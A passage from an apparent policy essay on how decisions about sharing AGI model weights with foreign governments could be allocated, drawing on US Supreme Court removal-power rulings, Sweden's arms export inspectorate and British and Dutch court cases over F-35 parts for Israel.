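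Consultation explains only part of this, since the Treasury secretary can object to a swap line but cannot block it. The narrow purpose of the lines explains more. A dollar shortage abroad can raise borrowing costs in the United States, so the Fed can justify a swap line as part of the job Congress gave it. If the Fed began using the lines to reward countries for their votes at the United Nations, Congress would very probably intervene.

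The loans are also small commitments compared with a transfer of model weights. They last weeks or months, carry interest, are usually capped, and end when the borrower returns the dollars. If the Fed chose badly, it could decline to renew. In 2008 the Fed and the administration wanted much the same thing, so we can't tell from those lines what would happen if a president strongly opposed one.

The swap lines therefore support a modest exception to premise 2. An independent body can choose foreign recipients when elected leaders broadly agree on its purpose and the effects of its mistakes are short-lived. Short periods of remote access to AGI might meet the second condition, but leaders have not agreed on a purpose comparable to preventing a dollar shortage. Transferring the weights meets neither condition.

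### *Trump v. Slaughter*

The independence of American agencies long rested on a legal case that began with a firing at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices. In 1933 Franklin Roosevelt fired one of its commissioners, William Humphrey, a conservative who was likely to obstruct the New Deal. The law allowed removal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, none of which Roosevelt alleged. Humphrey died soon afterwards, and the executor of his estate sued for his unpaid salary.

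In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously against Roosevelt, reasoning that the FTC mostly assisted Congress and the courts, so its work was "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial" rather than executive. Justice George Sutherland wrote the opinion, and a year later he wrote *Curtiss-Wright*, which gave a sweeping account of the president's power in foreign affairs. He evidently saw no conflict between protecting commissioners who regulated business at home and giving the president wide discretion abroad. A board that decided which states could have AGI would have been a hard case even for him, because it would be an independent commission making foreign policy.

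In March 2025 Trump fired two Democratic FTC commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, because keeping them was "inconsistent with [his] Administration's priorities". Slaughter sued. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), six Supreme Court justices ruled for Trump and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*.

Chief Justice John Roberts began with the Constitution's statement that executive power belongs to a president. He reasoned that a president cannot carry out all the laws alone, so others must help, and the president must be able to dismiss them because he answers for what they do. Roberts relied on Hamilton's argument about blame in *Federalist 70* and wrote that when officials use power badly, people should know "whom to blame—and whom to fire". He added that the first Congress had accepted the president's power of removal in 1789.

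Roberts then said the FTC is executive because it writes rules with the force of law, decides cases against companies in its own proceedings, and sues in federal court. He did not define the outer limits of executive power. He noted that bodies that only investigate and inform Congress may fall outside it, and he left open the status of specialised courts such as the Tax Court.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting with two colleagues, replied that the Constitution does not mention removal and so leaves the matter largely to Congress and the president. Those two branches had been creating commissions protected from removal for about 140 years, and courts had upheld the FTC's own protection since 1935. She argued that some decisions should not depend on who is "owed a favor by those in office", and her first example was nuclear energy.

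Her concern applies to AGI because a president may owe favours to a chip maker or bear a grudge against a developer. Roberts replied for the majority that agencies protected from the president are still subject to politics, since they often become more obedient to Congress. Congress would set the budget of a board that licensed AGI exports, and its members could press the board to favour companies in their districts.

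Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result but worried about the consequences. He wrote that accountability to voters is good but "cannot be the only thing". Congress had given these agencies power to make rules and judge disputes, perhaps because it expected them to be independent. The president now controls all of that power, and he could veto any attempt by Congress to take some of it back.

### *Trump v. Cook*

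In August 2025 a housing official accused Lisa Cook, a governor of the Fed, of claiming two homes at once as her main residence to get cheaper mortgages. Less than half an hour after the accusation appeared on social media, Trump posted that she must resign. Five days later he announced that he had fired her. By law, a president may remove a governor only "for cause".

In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), five Supreme Court justices left Cook in office while the case continued. Roberts again wrote for the majority, joined by Justice Brett Kavanaugh and the three dissenters from *Slaughter*. They held that Cook should have received an explanation of the evidence and a chance to reply. They did not decide whether the accusation was true or whether Trump could eventually remove her.

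The majority also said, on historical grounds, that the governors' protection is constitutional. Congress chartered the First Bank of the United States in 1791 and the Second in 1816. Private shareholders chose most directors of both banks, so the president could not control either bank. Hamilton had wanted this because even the suspicion that politicians were running the bank would damage its credit. Roberts concluded that the Fed continues this tradition of keeping monetary policy away from politics.

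Hamilton's point is a version of the commitment argument for delegation, and that argument also applies to promises of access to AGI. But the Court relied on the tradition's age as well as its usefulness, and AGI has no equivalent of the First Bank.

Justice Clarence Thomas thought the historical comparison was wrong. The early banks had no official power over anyone, while the Fed's board regulates other banks, fines them and bars people from the industry. He argued that under *Slaughter*'s reasoning this is executive power, and the president may dismiss anyone who uses it. The majority did not really deny that the board has this power. Thomas therefore has a good case that the two rulings are hard to reconcile, though he was the only justice who would have ended the Fed's independence.

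The other three dissenters objected mainly to the Court's haste. Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Gorsuch, said the Court should have handled an early request for temporary relief with a brief order. Justice Amy Coney Barrett pointed out that the government had not challenged the protection, so nobody had argued the question properly. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) nevertheless treats the constitutional point as part of the Court's holding. Five justices agreed to it, so lower courts will probably follow it.

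### What the rulings mean for an American AGI board

If Congress created a five-member board to license foreign access to AGI and let the president remove members only for misconduct, the courts would almost certainly strike down that limit on removal. The board would write rules for developers, decide applications and penalise companies that broke its conditions. These powers are very similar to the ones that made the FTC an executive agency in *Slaughter*. The board's involvement in foreign affairs would make the limit even harder to defend.

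Congress could not solve the problem by giving the job to the Fed. In a footnote in *Cook*, the majority said it was not suggesting that Congress could give the Fed new regulatory powers that have little to do with monetary policy, and choosing which allies may hold model weights would be such a power.

When the Supreme Court has struck down a protection from dismissal, it has usually kept the rest of the statute. If it did so here, the board would keep its power to approve transfers, but the president could dismiss any member who refused one. A law meant to check the president would instead give him a new licensing power. Congress could guard against this by writing that if the members lose their protection, the board's power to approve transfers ends and a ban on transfers applies. Such a clause would have a good chance of working, because courts try to follow what Congress wanted when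 they decide which parts of a law survive.

A body with narrower powers might keep its independence. Congress could place inspectors in the legislative branch, as it did with the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending. The inspectors could visit an ally's data centre, test whether a thief could copy the model's weights, and report what they found. *Slaughter* does not rule this out, because investigating and informing Congress may not be executive work.

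Giving the report legal force would raise a constitutional problem. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) the Court struck down a law that let the head of that same audit office, whom Congress can remove, calculate budget cuts that the president then had to make. A law that barred the president from sending weights abroad without the office's security certificate might fail for the same reason. Inspectors working for Congress could therefore be independent but could probably only advise. A binding certificate would probably have to come from inspectors in the executive branch, who would not be independent.

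Congress could get around this by using the advice itself. It could ban transfers of weights by statute and, after reading its inspectors' report, pass a law lifting the ban for a particular ally. This would be slow, but a transfer takes months to prepare anyway. Congress could also create a specialised court for disputes about certificates, though the Supreme Court did not decide in *Slaughter* whether the president may dismiss judges of that kind.

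The rulings limit which officials Congress can protect from dismissal, but Congress can still ban transfers to uncertified sites, require inspections, and make officials publish their findings before the president acts. The president could dismiss an inspector who refused to sign a certificate, but he would have to do so openly, and a replacement who signed the next day would face difficult questions.

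Civil service law also gives ordinary staff some protection by limiting the reasons for firing them. But Gorsuch noted that the government moved tens of thousands more posts outside those rules in 2026. The engineers who test a data centre may therefore have less job security than they would have had a few years ago.

### A ruling about law, not legitimacy

*Slaughter* strongly states the case for elected control, but it interprets only the US Constitution. Britain or Sweden, which are not bound by Article II, could give power over exports to a body whose members are protected from removal. Even in the United States, a constitutional amendment could permit the board that *Slaughter* rules out. Any argument that such a board is illegitimate therefore needs a reason that would still apply after the amendment.

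Roberts's point about blame is such a reason, because it does not depend on what Congress did in 1789 and applies to a British minister as much as to an American president. But it cannot be a complete test of legitimacy for anyone who accepts *Cook*, because voters who dislike an interest rate cannot dismiss the governors who set it. Most democracies tolerate this in central banks because the task is limited and the goal is public. A similar bank existed in 1791, which may settle a constitutional question but does not give today's voters any more control.

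Sotomayor's argument also leaves the question of legitimacy open. The protected commissions have some democratic authority because elected politicians created them. But the Congress that did so may have been elected decades ago, and a voter angry about a decision today still has to work out who is responsible for it.

A lawful arrangement can also be hard to defend. After *Slaughter*, a president may direct an agency's decisions on foreign access to AGI, dismiss members who disagree and, unless Congress requires publication, keep the reasons secret. Voters might not know that anyone had disagreed.

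## Sweden's arms export agency

In Sweden, the Inspectorate of Strategic Products (ISP) decides nearly all companies' applications to export arms, and the constitution forbids ministers to tell it how to decide. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, American courts would probably not let Congress protect a licensing body in this way. Sweden is therefore a better test of whether an independent agency can make decisions that affect alliances and still follow an elected government's foreign policy.

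### The rule against ministerial direction

The Swedish government writes the ordinances its agencies work under, proposes their budgets and appoints their heads. But under chapter 12 of the Instrument of Government, the central part of the constitution, no public authority, including parliament and ministers, may determine how an agency decides a particular case that involves applying a law or using public power over a private party. A minister who pressed an agency for a particular result would risk public criticism from parliament's Committee on the Constitution, which examines how ministers do their jobs.

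ISP says it opened on 1 February 1996, when Sweden merged its war materiel inspectorate with the ministries' export control work. It had 124 employees in 2025, and its annual report, *Årsredovisning 2025*, says it has more than tripled in size since 2022. Its last director-general, Carl Johan Wieslander, served from 2020 until his appointment ended in March 2026. Swedish law lets the government move an agency head to another state post during a term if the agency's interests require it, so ISP's head has less protection than American commissioners used to have, and the agency's independence depends mostly on the ban on instructions.

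### What the agency has to weigh

The Military Equipment Act allows a licence only if there are security or defence policy reasons for the export and the export does not conflict with Sweden's international obligations or foreign policy. ISP therefore has to judge what Sweden's foreign policy permits, although it does not make that policy.

The government's guidelines help ISP decide whether to license an export. They are not formally binding, but governments have presented them to parliament in bills to ensure broad support. The Swedish Government's *Ett modernt och anpassat regelverk för krigsmateriel* (2026), a bill to modernise the rules, explains how ISP uses them. A United Nations (UN) or European Union (EU) arms embargo rules out an export. Other obstacles, such as a war involving the buyer, count against a licence, but ISP weighs them against Sweden's interest in the sale. ISP also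 applies the EU's eight criteria for arms exports and the UN Arms Trade Treaty.

Suppose a Swedish company hopes to sell radar to a country that has never bought Swedish arms. ISP considers the sale several times:

1. The company reports its marketing abroad, and ISP may warn it at a regular meeting that a licence is unlikely.
2. The company can ask for a preliminary decision in writing, which does not bind ISP later.
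3. At least four weeks before making a binding offer, the company must notify ISP, which can forbid the offer.
4. If the buyer accepts, the company applies for an export licence.

The director-general can consult the Export Control Council at any of these stages. Parliament decided to set up the council's forerunner in 1984, and the government reorganised that body when it created ISP. Every party in parliament has a seat on the council. The director-general chairs the meetings and chooses most of the cases. Foreign Ministry officials present their assessment of the buyer's country, and Defence Ministry officials explain what the sale would mean for Sweden's defence. The members then give their advice before the director-general decides.

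Council members can read the file on any export application. Their discussions are secret, because publicity could make a company lose its deal and because the ministry's views on foreign governments are confidential.

The Foreign Ministry's assessments also guide ISP in later cases involving the same country. This gives ministers a lot of influence even when they give ISP no instructions. If the ministry says that selling arms to a country would damage Swedish foreign policy, the director-general can hardly grant a licence, because the law allows one only when there is no such damage.

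After consulting the Council, ISP must refer to the government any case that raises a question of principle or is otherwise especially important. According to the 2026 bill, the purpose is to keep the government responsible for how practice develops. The government can also order ISP to refer a whole category of cases, such as every export to one country during a crisis.

But elected leaders can take over a case only before ISP decides it. Nobody can appeal against ISP's decision to grant or refuse a licence, and ministers can't override it the way the American president overrode a regulator to send uranium to India.

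### Few refusals and fewer referrals

ISP processed 1,598 applications to export military equipment in 2025, up from 1,085 in 2021, according to the Swedish Government's annual report to parliament, *Strategic Export Controls in 2025* (2026). ISP granted 951 licences for sales, worth about 47 billion kronor. Its one formal refusal stopped a company from making an offer to a buyer in Vietnam.

| Period | Formal refusals |
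|---|---|
| 2006–2010 | 17 |
| 2011–2015 | 79 |
| 2016–2020 | 96 |
| 2021–2025 | 24 |

These figures are a poor measure of how strict ISP is. It gives most of its negative answers informally at the marketing meetings, so companies seldom apply for licences they will not get. About 80 per cent of Sweden's arms exports in 2025 also went to 39 established partner countries, where refusals are unlikely. Giving negative answers early and informally saves companies money and spares Sweden diplomatic quarrels, but it also prevents outsiders from knowing how often ISP turns a sale down, or why.

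The government probably decides very few cases. ISP must consult the Council before referring a case to the government, and the Council considered six matters at five meetings in 2025. ISP is therefore unlikely to have referred more than six cases that year, although it received nearly 3,000 cases about military equipment.

Elected leaders still make some of the largest decisions. When Sweden gives weapons to Ukraine, the government decides on the gift and parliament approves it. ISP then issues the export licences, 47 of them in 2025. The agency's discretion matters much more when a company wants to sell weapons. The same distinction would matter for AGI, because a government might own the model it wanted to share, or might only be deciding whether a private developer could share its model.

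Since March 2022 ISP has also been responsible for sending staff abroad to count exported anti-tank and portable air-defence weapons and check that the buyer still has them. The 39 partner countries are exempt. Inspectors could count AI chips in much the same way, but counting would not reveal that a government had copied model weights.

### Turkey in 2019 and 2022

In October 2019 Turkey attacked Kurdish-held areas of northern Syria. Sweden's foreign minister, Ann Linde, believed the attack violated international law, according to FUF, a Swedish forum on international development. ISP's head said the agency would revoke all existing permits for Turkey. Berdnyk reported on the news site Swedes in the States that there were two such permits.

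It is hard to tell whether ISP was following the minister. The guidelines already named armed conflict as a reason to revoke a licence, so ISP could have reached the same result even if Linde had said nothing. A company that lost a licence could have challenged the revocation in an administrative court, which it cannot do when ISP refuses a new licence. ISP refused exports to Turkey 23 times between 2016 and 2020, far more often than to any other country.

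The government's priorities changed when Russia invaded Ukraine. Sweden applied to join NATO in May 2022 and needed the agreement of every member, including Turkey, which wanted arms exports to resume, among other things. Karl Evertsson, who led ISP's work on military equipment, told Swedish media that there was no embargo and that ISP judged each application separately. He added that the NATO discussions could affect its assessment, according to the Turkish news site Bianet.

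On 28 June, at the NATO summit in Madrid, Sweden, Finland and Turkey signed a memorandum confirming that there were no arms embargoes between them and that Sweden was changing its export rules for NATO allies. ISP published a clarification about exports to Turkey two days later. On 30 September it announced that it had allowed exports of electronic equipment, software and technical assistance in the previous three months. TRT World's *Sweden resumes arms exports to Türkiye, moves closer to NATO* (2022) noted that the agency named no companies or products.

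In a statement reproduced in DefenceTalk's *Sweden allows military exports to Turkey after NATO application*, ISP explained its decision by citing the government's view that NATO membership was the best protection for Sweden. It said the application "to a large degree strengthens the defence and security policy arguments" for exports to NATO members, including Turkey.

An AFP report published by DefenceTalk called the decision an apparent concession to Turkey. The Financial Express' *Sweden resumes arms exports to Türkiye* (2022), which drew on the Chinese news agency Xinhua, described the licences as part of Sweden's agreement with Turkey in the NATO negotiations.

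Both explanations can be true. There is no public evidence that a minister instructed ISP, and a minister would not have needed to. By applying to NATO and signing the memorandum, the government changed the foreign policy that ISP had to take into account. In 2024 the government gave parliament almost the same justification that ISP had given in 2022.

This complicates the argument that only elected leaders can trade access. Swedish ministers could not promise Turkey a particular licence, but they could promise to change the general rules, and Turkey signed the memorandum on that basis. The bargain was slow to work, though, and Turkey's parliament did not approve Sweden's NATO membership until January 2024.

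ISP can also be criticised for not referring the first application to the government, because whether to resume arms exports to a country while seeking its consent to join an alliance looks very much like a question of principle. A referral would have required the government to make the decision itself, but ISP announced the approvals as its own. TurDef's *Sweden lifted arms ban on Turkiye* reported that the licences were for follow-on deliveries, meaning spare parts and other items connected with earlier sales. This is a possible defence, since the guidelines are lenient about such deliveries.

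### A test of democracy

In April 2018 Sweden made the buyer's democratic status a central condition for arms exports, alongside respect for human rights. A committee with members from the parties in parliament had prepared the change, and a broad majority supported it. The weaker a country's democracy, the less room ISP has to grant a licence, and grave democratic deficiencies count as an obstacle to granting one. The government describes this condition as unique to Sweden in its export report.

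The United Arab Emirates is a hard case because its people cannot vote out their rulers, but it is a major buyer of Swedish radar aircraft. ISP refused exports to the Emirates eight times between 2016 and 2020, but did not formally refuse any in the next five years. In 2024 Sweden delivered the country two airborne radar systems worth around six billion kronor. In 2025 ISP granted seven more licences worth 239 million kronor.

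All seven were for follow-on deliveries. Under the guidelines, ISP should normally allow these unless there is an absolute bar such as an EU embargo, and a lack of democracy is not an absolute bar. If Sweden approved the original sale before 15 April 2018, ISP still uses the older guidelines, which had no democracy condition. The condition therefore affects new customers much more than existing ones.

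Sweden makes this exception because few governments would buy an aircraft if a change in Swedish rules could cut off its spare parts. But the exception is large. Of the 88 licences that ISP granted in 2025 for countries outside its usual circle of partners, 80 were for follow-on deliveries. Turkey received four of the other eight.

A legislature that set a democratic standard for sharing AGI would face the same problem with countries that already had access. Those countries would want newer models and replacement chips, and an exception for existing users could leave the standard with little effect.

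### The reform of 2026

Parliament adopted the government's bill on 9 June 2026, and it took effect on 1 August, according to Vinge's *Changes in the regulatory framework for military equipment and export control* (2026), a note from a Swedish law firm. ISP still decides licences, but the guidelines now treat NATO allies more favourably:

- An ally's need for equipment can justify an export, even if Sweden's own forces do not need the product.
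- ISP should presume that cooperation with allies fits Swedish security and defence policy, while still assessing each case.
- If someone attacks an ally, Sweden's duty to help defend it takes precedence over the usual obstacles, including the fact that the ally is at war.

The Swedish Defence University objected that joining NATO did not legally require an easier procedure. The Swedish Peace and Arbitration Society, which campaigns for disarmament, also opposed the change. The government replied that collective defence was now central to Swedish policy, and that ISP could still refuse a sale to an ally. Left and Green members of parliament's foreign affairs committee filed six reservations against parts of the bill.

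This was a more open way to change policy on Turkey than the licences of 2022. The government proposed a rule, its critics answered in public, and elected members voted. But it came almost four years after ISP began to treat the NATO application as a reason to approve exports.

### Who answers for a licence

A Swedish voter who disliked the 2022 licences would have struggled to decide whom to blame. The government had signed the memorandum and set the foreign policy that ISP applied, but ISP granted the licences, and the constitution did not let the government decide ISP's cases. Hamilton feared this kind of confusion over blame, and Swedish ministers can cite the constitution when they blame ISP.

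The arrangement also lets a government deny that it has imposed an embargo when foreign buyers experience one. FUF points out that Sweden never formally imposed an arms embargo on Turkey, but that probably made little difference to Turkish customers after ISP revoked the permits in 2019.

Secrecy makes it even harder to assign blame. In March 2024, ISP explained that it had left one recipient country's name out of its 2023 export statistics. Members of the Export Control Council can see information that is withheld from the public, but they may not be free to discuss it.

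Defenders of the system can argue that an agency applies the same guidelines to every company and keeps its experience when governments change. This is a good argument for the thousands of routine cases, where ministers would add delay and might favour a company in their own district. It is less convincing for Turkey, because ISP's decision changed when the government's needs changed.

Cross-party advice is a stronger defence. Opposition members can examine a sale before the company signs a contract, whereas members of the US Congress usually learn of a sale after the executive has negotiated it. Sharing secrets with the opposition could discourage it from criticising the government, but the Left and Green parties, which both have seats on the Council, still opposed parts of the 2026 reform. Members of parliament also filed 34 proposals in response to the 2025 export report, according to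 the Riksdag.

The duty to refer the hardest cases should resolve the complaint about responsibility, since the government then has to decide them. But ISP normally judges which cases are hard enough to refer, and a government that would rather avoid a decision has little reason to ask for a case. A clearer rule would list the cases that must go to elected leaders. Sweden does something like this with nuclear exports, which another agency licenses. For a first transaction, the Foreign Ministry obtains the buyer government's promises not to use the items for weapons and to accept international inspections. The licensing agency obtains these promises for later transactions.

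## Courts asked to stop F-35 parts for Israel

In Sweden nobody can appeal against ISP's decision to license an arms export, but campaigners in Britain and the Netherlands can ask a court to stop an export. Groups in both countries sued over parts for the F-35 fighter jet after Israel's military response to the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. Courts are also independent bodies, but they act only when somebody sues, and they judge whether a decision was lawful, not whether it was wise.

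Eight partner countries, led by the United States, build and maintain the F-35. Israel is a customer and can draw spare parts from a shared pool that the US government owns. Britain is the second-largest supplier and the only source of many essential parts, including ejection seats. The Netherlands hosts one of three international hubs that store parts, according to the Dutch law journal NJB.

### The British exemption

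The Business and Trade Secretary controls arms exports through licences under the Export Control Act 2002. The Act requires the minister to publish guidance on using this power. Anyone who uses the power must "have regard to" the guidance, which is a weaker duty than having to follow it.

The guidance in force in 2024 was the Strategic Export Licensing Criteria of December 2021. Under Criterion One, the government will not grant a licence that would breach Britain's treaty obligations. Under Criterion Two, it will refuse a licence if there is a "clear risk" that the items might help someone commit a serious violation of international humanitarian law, which protects civilians and prisoners in war. But the minister who announced the criteria kept the right to take "specific measures" in specific cases and announce them to Parliament.

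British officials reviewed Israel's conduct repeatedly after October 2023. In June 2024 they still thought Israel was committed to obeying humanitarian law, but in July they concluded that it was not, mainly because of its treatment of detainees and the war's effect on civilians. The Foreign Secretary advised that there was a clear risk and said he could reach no other conclusion.

The Defence Secretary warned that Britain could not keep its F-35 parts from Israel without disrupting supplies to every other user, including NATO allies facing Russia. Civil servants told the Business and Trade Secretary that he could apply the criteria to these parts or make an exception for them. On 2 September 2024 he suspended licences for equipment that Israel might use in Gaza, but exempted F-35 parts unless exporters could identify them as going to Israel. He told Parliament the same day.

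The government had therefore found that its own test for refusing a licence was met, but it kept licensing the parts. Al-Haq, a Palestinian human rights organisation, asked the High Court to rule the exemption unlawful.

### *Al-Haq* in the High Court

The judges, Males and Steyn (2025), heard the case over four days in May, and on 30 June they refused Al-Haq permission to bring its claim. Much of their judgment concerns treaties, which British courts do not normally interpret unless Parliament has written them into domestic law. Ministers make treaties, so if treaties automatically became law, ministers could change the law without Parliament.

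An exception applies when a court has to read a treaty to settle a question of domestic law, which lawyers call a "domestic foothold". Al-Haq argued that Criterion One provided such a foothold because the government had promised in its own policy to respect its treaties. Judges had accepted similar reasoning about guidance on victims of human trafficking that the government had written to carry out a European convention.

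Males and Steyn gave three independent reasons for rejecting the argument:

- The real choice was whether Britain would stay in a defence programme vital to its security. The constitution leaves that choice to an executive "democratically accountable to Parliament and the electorate".
- The minister had openly departed from the criteria, so there was no application of them for a court to check.
- Even if he had applied them, the court could ask only whether his view of the treaties was tenable, meaning reasonable enough to defend. They thought it was.

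The first reason closely resembles premise 2 of the argument for elected control. The judges quoted Lord Hoffmann, who wrote after the attacks of September 11, 2001 that people will accept the consequences of national security decisions only if the decisions are made by "persons whom the people have elected and whom they can remove". He treated this requirement as separate from expertise, so a panel of the country's best defence analysts would not meet it. But, like the majority in *Waterman*, he was writing about how far judges should defer, not about whether Parliament could give part of such a decision to someone else.

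The judges also relied on a 2008 case about a corruption investigation into the arms company BAE Systems. The Serious Fraud Office had dropped the investigation after Saudi Arabia threatened to stop cooperating against terrorism. The Attorney General told Parliament that the decision complied with an anti-bribery treaty, and campaigners wanted a court to check whether he was right. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, refused. Lord Bingham worried that officials might stop trying to follow treaties if saying they had followed one exposed them to lawsuits.

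### Testing the government's evidence

Males and Steyn examined whether the exemption was rational. Al-Haq argued that Britain could tell the operators of the spares pool not to send British parts to Israel. The government replied that the agreement between the partner countries did not allow this, but the agreement was secret.

The judges therefore held part of the hearing behind closed doors. Special advocates, lawyers who can see secret evidence and argue the claimant's side without disclosing it, tested the government's claims. One of them accepted that Britain could not keep its parts from reaching Israel by acting alone. The judges deferred to ministers on the value of the alliance, but they provided a check on this factual question that Parliament and the public could not have provided.

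Al-Haq also complained that ministers had set out in detail the harm of leaving the programme but had never estimated how grave the violations in Gaza might be. The judges acknowledged that even the secret evidence contained no such estimate. They held that ministers could rationally believe that no estimate would have changed the result.

This is the least convincing part of the judgment. The government did not claim that harm in Gaza could never outweigh the F-35 programme, so some level of harm should have changed its answer. It had not worked out how close that level was. But a claimant has to show that the minister's process was irrational, and a court cannot intervene just because it would have preferred a more careful process.

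### The appeal and its critics

The Court of Appeal refused permission to appeal on 12 November 2025. Dingemans (2025), in *Al-Haq v SSBT*, with two colleagues agreeing, relied mostly on the finding that the minister had set the criteria aside. If the minister had not applied the policy, it did not matter whether judges could interpret the treaties it mentioned. Dingemans agreed that the executive decides whether national security outweighs concerns about Israel's compliance, but he left open whether his court would have described the limits on judges as the High Court did. He also noted that courts should not normally cite refusals of permission like these as precedents, so the High Court's broadest statements may carry less weight than they seem to.

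The obvious criticism is that a minister can escape review by announcing that he is not following his own policy, which he will most want to do when the policy forbids what he plans. Tan (2025) asked whether the High Court's ruling in *R (Al-Haq) v Business and Trade Secretary* was a "death knell" for bringing treaties into court through government policy. The law firm HSF Kramer presented the ruling as affirming orthodox principles.

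Defenders can point out that a minister still needs a good reason to depart from a published policy, and that a court will examine the reason, though with great deference on security. The exemption was also fairly open, much more so than the American order on the Claude models in June 2026. The public could read the rule, learn that the government thought the clear-risk test was met, and see which minister had made an exception.

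Openness does not guarantee much accountability, however. Britain had held a general election in July 2024, two months before the decision, so voters might have to wait almost five years for the next one, and would then be judging the government on everything else too. The people in Gaza whom the aircraft might harm could not vote in it. A court was one of the few British institutions where an organisation speaking for them could demand an answer. *UK's new Israel sanctions haven't suspended any weapons transfers* (Prager, September 2026) reported that planned British measures against trade with Israeli settlements had not stopped any arms transfers. An election would not show whether British voters approved of that policy or cared more about other things.

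### The Dutch order to stop exports

Since 2016 a permanent Dutch licence had let exporters send F-35 parts to several countries, including Israel. The minister for foreign trade reviewed the licence after the war in Gaza began and left it unchanged. Oxfam Novib and two other organisations asked a court to stop the exports. A district court judge refused in summary proceedings, a fast procedure for urgent cases.

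On 12 February 2024 the Court of Appeal in The Hague reversed that decision. It found a clear risk that Israel would use F-35s to commit serious violations of humanitarian law in Gaza and ordered the state to stop exporting parts to Israel within seven days of receiving the judgment. The government changed its licences that month to exclude Israel.

Two months later, after Iran attacked Israel, the lower house of parliament passed a motion asking ministers to reconsider the export licences and see how shipments could resume as soon as possible, according to the Dutch government's *Wapenexportbeleid* (2024), a letter to parliament on arms export policy. People who think judges should stay out of foreign policy can cite this case, because the court had stopped exports that the minister had allowed and parliament wanted to restart. But the house also told ministers to take the court's ruling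 into account.

The government appealed. Its lawyers argued that a Dutch ban was effectively meaningless because the United States would deliver the parts anyway, according to the trade publication WorldECR (2025). They also argued that the courts should give the state wide discretion over security and foreign policy.

### What the Dutch Supreme Court left to the minister

The Supreme Court of the Netherlands gave its judgment on 3 October 2025. It explained in *Minister must perform reassessment of licence to export F-35 parts to Israel* (2025) that a Dutch decree forbids the minister to grant an arms export licence when certain international obligations rule it out. Those obligations come from the Arms Trade Treaty and the EU's Common Position on arms exports and are part of Dutch law, so Dutch judges did not need to find a legal basis in a policy document.

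The court left two questions to the minister:

- The minister may decide whether to reassess an existing licence when circumstances change. Nothing in the treaty or the EU rules requires it.
- The minister, not a judge, assesses whether there is a clear risk of serious violations.

It also imposed three requirements:

- A minister who chooses to reassess a licence must apply the clear-risk test.
- If the minister finds a clear risk, exporters may no longer use the licence for those goods.
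- Because the minister had not applied that test in 2023, the government had to reassess the licence within six weeks.

In 2023 the minister had asked whether foreign policy and security considerations, taken together, weighed against supplying Israel. An export could pass that test despite a clear risk of war crimes if the minister valued the alliance highly enough. Under the clear-risk test, the minister cannot weigh the alliance against that risk.

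The appeal court had noticed the mistake but then assessed the risk itself. The Supreme Court held that the appeal court should have sent the question back to the minister. Campaigners can challenge the new decision in a civil court, but judges must review it with great restraint.

Both sides claimed some success. The claimants' lawyers, Prakken d'Oliveira, said that the Supreme Court had partly agreed with the state but had still granted their clients' claim. In *Wapenexportbeleid* (2025), its letter to parliament three days after the ruling, the Dutch government welcomed confirmation that foreign policy decisions belong to the government under parliament's supervision. It also accepted that ministers could not consider wider foreign policy interests when applying the test. These statements are compatible because the government still made foreign policy, but the law had already ruled out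 one of its options.

### The minister's new decision

The Dutch government finished its reassessment on 13 November, a day before the deadline, and kept Israel excluded. In a letter the next day, it explained that a ceasefire had begun on 10 October and that a month was too short to judge whether it would last. It promised another review within six months. In mid-May 2026, it completed that review, kept the exclusion, and again promised another within six months.

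In its November letter, the Dutch government did not say whether it had found a clear risk. Members of the lower house asked ministers to share their assessment of each criterion, not only the outcome, so that parliament could check it (Tweede Kamer, 2025). The government replied that it had applied the ordinary EU criteria, and it pointed to its public reports on licence decisions. The Supreme Court's order required ministers to apply the correct test, but it did not require them to publish their reasoning.

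The lack of a duty to reassess is a bigger weakness. A minister who expects an unwelcome answer can leave an old licence in place and never apply the test. Verfassungsblog's *A Judicial Compromise* (2025) criticises the court for reading the treaty and the EU rules too literally and giving too little weight to their purpose. It suggests that another approach could have produced a partly different result, though it agrees that courts should be cautious about foreign policy. Even if the court read the rules correctly, lawmakers could fix the problem by specifying when a minister must reassess a licence. A law on remote access to AGI would need such a provision, because an ally's government could change long after the ally first received access.

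The appeal court's order stopped the exports for almost 20 months before the Supreme Court held that the appeal court had gone too far. Supporters of elected control complain that this is a long time for a mistake about who should decide. But the government could have resumed shipments afterwards if its new assessment had allowed them, whereas nobody could recall parts that Israel had already fitted to its aircraft.

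Dutch judges forced their government to adopt restrictions that were similar in practice to those British ministers chose. Males and Steyn noted that the Netherlands had excluded Israel only as a direct destination, and that a Dutch court had refused to block parts sent there through other countries. Britain also stopped parts that exporters could identify as going to Israel.

### When the law sets a condition

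Both countries' export rules used the phrase "clear risk", but only the Dutch rule was binding. A British minister could find a clear risk and still license the parts, because Parliament required him only to take his guidance into account. A Dutch minister who made the same finding would have to stop the exports. A judge can check whether a minister followed a binding rule like this without deciding how important the alliance is.

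This is strong evidence against the claim that independent bodies can never judge foreign policy. It is weaker evidence for letting them choose the policy, since the Dutch Supreme Court would not let judges make their own assessment of the risk. Elected governments had accepted the condition by joining the treaty and agreeing to the EU rules. Later voters may find the condition hard to change because one country cannot rewrite an EU position by itself, but this also lets other countries rely on it.

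Britain's Parliament could impose a similar condition. Males and Steyn observed that nothing in the 2002 Act showed that Parliament intended to make ministers suspend a licence regardless of the harm to national security. If the Act had required ministers to do this whenever they found a clear risk, the exemption of September 2024 would have been unlawful, and a court could have said so without reading secret defence papers. But on the government's evidence, Britain would also have had to stop supplying the entire F-35 programme until Parliament changed the law. Legislators who want a binding condition therefore have to decide beforehand whether anyone may waive it.

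They also have to write it clearly. Article 7 of the Arms Trade Treaty forbids an export if there is an "overriding risk" of serious violations. The British government interprets this as allowing it to weigh the danger to civilians against the benefits to peace and security, so ministers keep much of the choice that the treaty seems to remove.

Al-Haq also relied on the Geneva Conventions, which oblige states to "ensure respect" for their rules. Britain thinks this covers only people under its own jurisdiction, while the International Committee of the Red Cross thinks states must also try to make other states comply. The government conceded that its reading may be a minority view. To rule against Britain on this point, the High Court would have had to choose between these interpretations and, in effect, condemn Israel's conduct of the war. The court's caution here is easier to defend than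 it would be if a minister had broken a clear rule passed by Parliament.

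## How an AGI sharing decision could be divided

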